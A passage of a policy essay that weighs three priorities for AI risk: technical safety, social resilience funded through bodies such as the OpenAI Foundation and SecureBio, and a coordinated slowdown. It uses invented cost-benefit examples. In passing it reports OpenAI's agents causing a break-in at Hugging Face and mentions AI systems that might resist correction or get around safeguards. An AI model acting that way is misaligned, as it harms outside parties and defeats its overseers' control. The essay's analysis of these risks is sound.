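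The foundation could afford much more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of its stake would be over $8 billion. To raise that much, the foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares or borrow against them, because it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

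Another drawback of relying on this money is that the foundation becomes richer as OpenAI grows. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks and has accepted a grant from the foundation for a pathogen early-warning system. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* says that the grant won't influence what the organisation reports and that the foundation agrees. There is no reason to doubt SecureBio's sincerity, but an evaluator with several independent funders would find it easier to publish bad news about any one of them.

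Comparing total resilience spending with AI investment also makes resilience look more neglected than it is, because ordinary health and policing budgets pay for many of the same defences. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than $260 million in grants over the years, and much of that work would help against a pathogen whether or not AI was involved. A small sum can also make a large difference if it is well spent, for example on a second maintainer for a program that billions of devices use.

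### Why resilience gets too little money

The main reason for underinvestment is that the benefits of resilience are spread over many people, while whoever builds it pays the whole cost. Suppose that a sewage-testing laboratory would cost £2 million a year and, by giving earlier warning of outbreaks, would save each of 50 hospitals £100,000. These figures are invented. Together the hospitals would save £5 million, so the laboratory is clearly worth building. But no single hospital would spend £2 million to save £100,000. In general, if a measure costs $c$ and saves each of $n$ organisations $b$, nobody will pay for it alone when

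$$b < c < nb.$$

The hospitals could split the bill and pay £40,000 each. But each would save money if the other 49 paid and it got the warnings free, so the agreement might collapse unless someone enforced it. Open-source software has the same problem, because companies can use it without helping the volunteers who repair it. So do DNA suppliers, who may lose orders to rivals if they screen their customers.

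A related problem is that AI companies bear only part of the harm their systems can do. OpenAI's agents caused the July break-in, but Hugging Face had to deal with it. A company that expects others to bear some of the harm from its mistakes will spend less on preventing them than society would want.

Governments can change these incentives. They can use taxes to pay for the sewage laboratory, or promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a cheap reusable respirator, so that a manufacturer has a reason to develop it. They can also make companies liable for the damage they cause, and insurers may then charge careful companies less. Liability works well for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where investigators could trace the culprit, but badly for a disaster whose damage exceeds everything the company owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

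Governments also underinvest in preparedness, partly because a minister who pays for masks today may leave office before anyone needs them. If the masks prevent a disaster, few voters will notice. A law that commits money for ten years would help. Publishing the results of surprise exercises would also help, because voters could see the gap before a disaster happens.

### How far ahead to plan

The order in which a country should close its gaps depends on how many years ahead it counts the benefits. Consider two gaps, again with invented numbers. Gap A causes 5 units of harm a year, and a year of work would halve it. Gap B causes 10 units a year, but it would take four years of work to halve. If a gap causes harm $c$ each year and takes $d$ years to halve, the harm avoided over $H$ years is

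$$S = \frac{c}{2}(H - d).$$

| | Gap A | Gap B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | 5 | 10 |
| Years of work before the harm halves | 1 | 4 |
| Harm avoided over 5 years | 10 | 5 |
| Harm avoided over 10 years | 22.5 | 30 |

Which gap is more pressing depends on the period over which harm is counted. Closing gap A avoids twice as much harm as closing gap B over five years, but the two are equal over seven years, and closing B avoids more over ten.

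A government might have an emergency inbox that nobody reads at night, which it could fix within weeks, and a shortage of intensive-care nurses, which would take much longer to fix. Someone who expects AI to transform society within five years has reason to favour fixing the inbox, because today's preparations would soon be out of date. Someone who expects slower change has more reason to train nurses.

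Most people aren't sure which of them is right. A planner who thought five and ten years equally likely would expect to avoid 16.25 units by closing gap A and 17.5 by closing gap B, so the choice would be close.

The answer changes again if the country means to close both gaps but has only one team. Starting with A avoids 47.5 units over ten years, while starting with B avoids 42.5. Closing B is worth more over that period, but delaying it by one year loses less than delaying A by four. A team that will eventually close every gap should therefore often start with the quick repairs.

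In practice, closing one gap also takes fewer resources from the others than this example suggests. The people who teach nurses can't improve OpenAI's sandboxes, and staffing an inbox takes almost no resources from either effort. A government can start many slow projects now and fix the quick problems in the same year. Ranking the gaps matters mainly when closing them requires the same scarce people, such as the few experts who understand both AI and computer security.

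The example also assumes that harm is steady and recoverable, so a late repair still prevents some of it. If Gap B could lead to a catastrophe that left people unable to repair anything, averages over ten years would greatly understate its importance.

### The case for putting technical safety first

The best argument for technical safety is that it deals with the dangers society can't adapt to, such as a very capable AI system that resists correction. Researchers have to solve that problem before such a system exists, and nobody knows how long that will take.

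Technical safety also protects many people at once. When OpenAI makes a model safer, everyone who might encounter it benefits. Protecting the same people without changing the model would mean preparing thousands of hospitals, power companies and town councils one by one. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator or funder can have a large effect by influencing them.

Some of the work is also quick. OpenAI didn't need a scientific breakthrough to switch on its monitors, and AI agents can already search cheaply for ways to fix well-understood failures.

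Technical safety does not help a clerk who loses her job to an AI system that follows its instructions, and it does little for people harmed by an open-weight model whose users have removed its safeguards.

### The case for putting social capacity first

Social capacity protects people no matter which AI company makes a mistake. A bank that checks large transfers by phone is safer from criminals whether they use a jailbroken model, a stolen one or no AI at all. SecureBio makes this argument for early warning of pathogens, which it says should not "depend on any single company’s safeguards". It also argues that models' abilities in biology tend to grow alongside their abilities in hacking, so their abilities in biology could also improve suddenly, as they did in cybersecurity.

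OpenAI's own history offers some support. Zaremba, who co-founded the company, says its early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as part of a larger problem that also requires independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. He compares AI with electricity. After Thomas Edison's power station began lighting part of Manhattan in 1882, people died from fires and shocks, and some cities debated giving up electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for children to use.

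The comparison with electricity supports Zaremba's case less than it seems to. As he says himself, making electricity safe took decades, and an AI system, unlike an electrical fault, might try to get around its safeguards.

The patching backlog after Claude Mythos Preview is a better argument, because the shortage was of engineers and maintainers outside the AI companies, and more alignment research wouldn't have reduced the backlog. Like masks, most defences of this kind are useful even if the worst fears about AI turn out to be wrong.

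Simons and colleagues fairly object that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Telling everyone to become more resilient can shift the burden from those who create a danger to those who live with it. This is a good reason to make AI companies pay for some of the defences, but a much weaker reason to go without them.

### The case for slowing down

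If safety research and social capacity are both behind, another option is to give them more time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also calls for a slower pace.

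The two invented gaps together cause 15 units of harm a year. If everyone could postpone that harm by a year, they would avoid 15 units over five years, as much as by closing both gaps. Over ten years, the delay would still avoid only 15 units, less than closing either gap alone. Slowing down is therefore most valuable to people who think they have little time, and less valuable the further ahead they can plan.

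The calculation leaves out the harms of delay, which would also postpone new medicines and better tools for defenders. If a model could prevent as many deaths as it might cause, a year without it would have no net benefit. Supporters of delay can reply that most of AI's benefits will still be there a year later, while some of its possible harms are permanent. That is a strong argument for delaying the most dangerous systems, but it does little to justify slowing AI in general.

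Amodei quickly won some support from rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But the companies' commitments so far cover only the first step, which is accepting embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can find problems and make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't slow development by themselves.

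Companies also have strong financial reasons to keep going. OpenAI raised a record $122 billion in March 2026 and was expected to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. CNA reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. It would be hard to deliver that growth to investors while delaying the products meant to produce it.

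Other powerful people oppose a general slowdown. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a model without a collective agreement, but it doesn't show that every company will. The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. A binding American limit is unlikely without federal support.

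The best objection to a slowdown is that some developers might not take part. Open-weight models were roughly four months behind the leaders in early 2026. If the leading companies stopped for four months and everyone else carried on, the others might catch up, and the next dangerous capability could appear first in a model that anyone can download. A badly designed slowdown could therefore leave defenders with less time to prepare than they had before, or none. The risk is smaller for systems that need enormous computing clusters, and if the followers make progress mainly by copying the leaders, since they would soon have less to copy.

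A sceptic might add that Amodei has something to gain, since a company with a strong model benefits if its rivals agree not to overtake it. This is a reason to let outsiders set and check the terms, but it has no bearing on whether slowing down is a good idea.

### Where the three priorities part

People who rank these priorities differently may agree on most of the facts. Their disagreement more likely comes from a few assumptions.

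One concerns whether society would survive its first serious failure. The less likely that seems, the more important technical safety and delay become.

Which gaps are most pressing also depends on how many developers will have dangerous models. As that number grows, slowing them all down gets harder, and defences that don't depend on the developer become more valuable. Some of these defences take years to build, so a government that puts off building social capacity until dangerous models are common will start too late.

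People also disagree about whether AI systems are unsafe because researchers don't know how to make them safe or because companies don't use what they already know. OpenAI had both problems in July. Funding research is the obvious remedy for a lack of knowledge, and delay would give the research time to work. But if companies aren't using what they know, more research will achieve little without regulation, liability or outside inspection.

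The case for slowing down also depends on whether people would use the extra time well, and the record is mixed. OpenAI greatly strengthened its safeguards within a few months of the attack on Hugging Face. But most of the reported flaws remained unpatched after Anthropic gave defenders a head start, and DNA screening rules took the United States decades. A pause would be easier to defend if it came with a list of work to finish, funding for that work and a date for checking the results. Otherwise, everyone might resume a year later with the same gaps and a more capable model.

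All three groups should be able to agree that society needs better information from inside AI companies. Safety researchers need records of how models fail. Hospitals and governments need to hear about dangerous capabilities and break-ins within days rather than months. Countries that agreed to slow down would need to know whether companies were complying. Evaluators with access to companies' incident records could help with all of this, and companies could grant that access almost immediately. If a government can fix only one gap this year, this is probably the best choice, because the government doesn't first have to decide which group is right.
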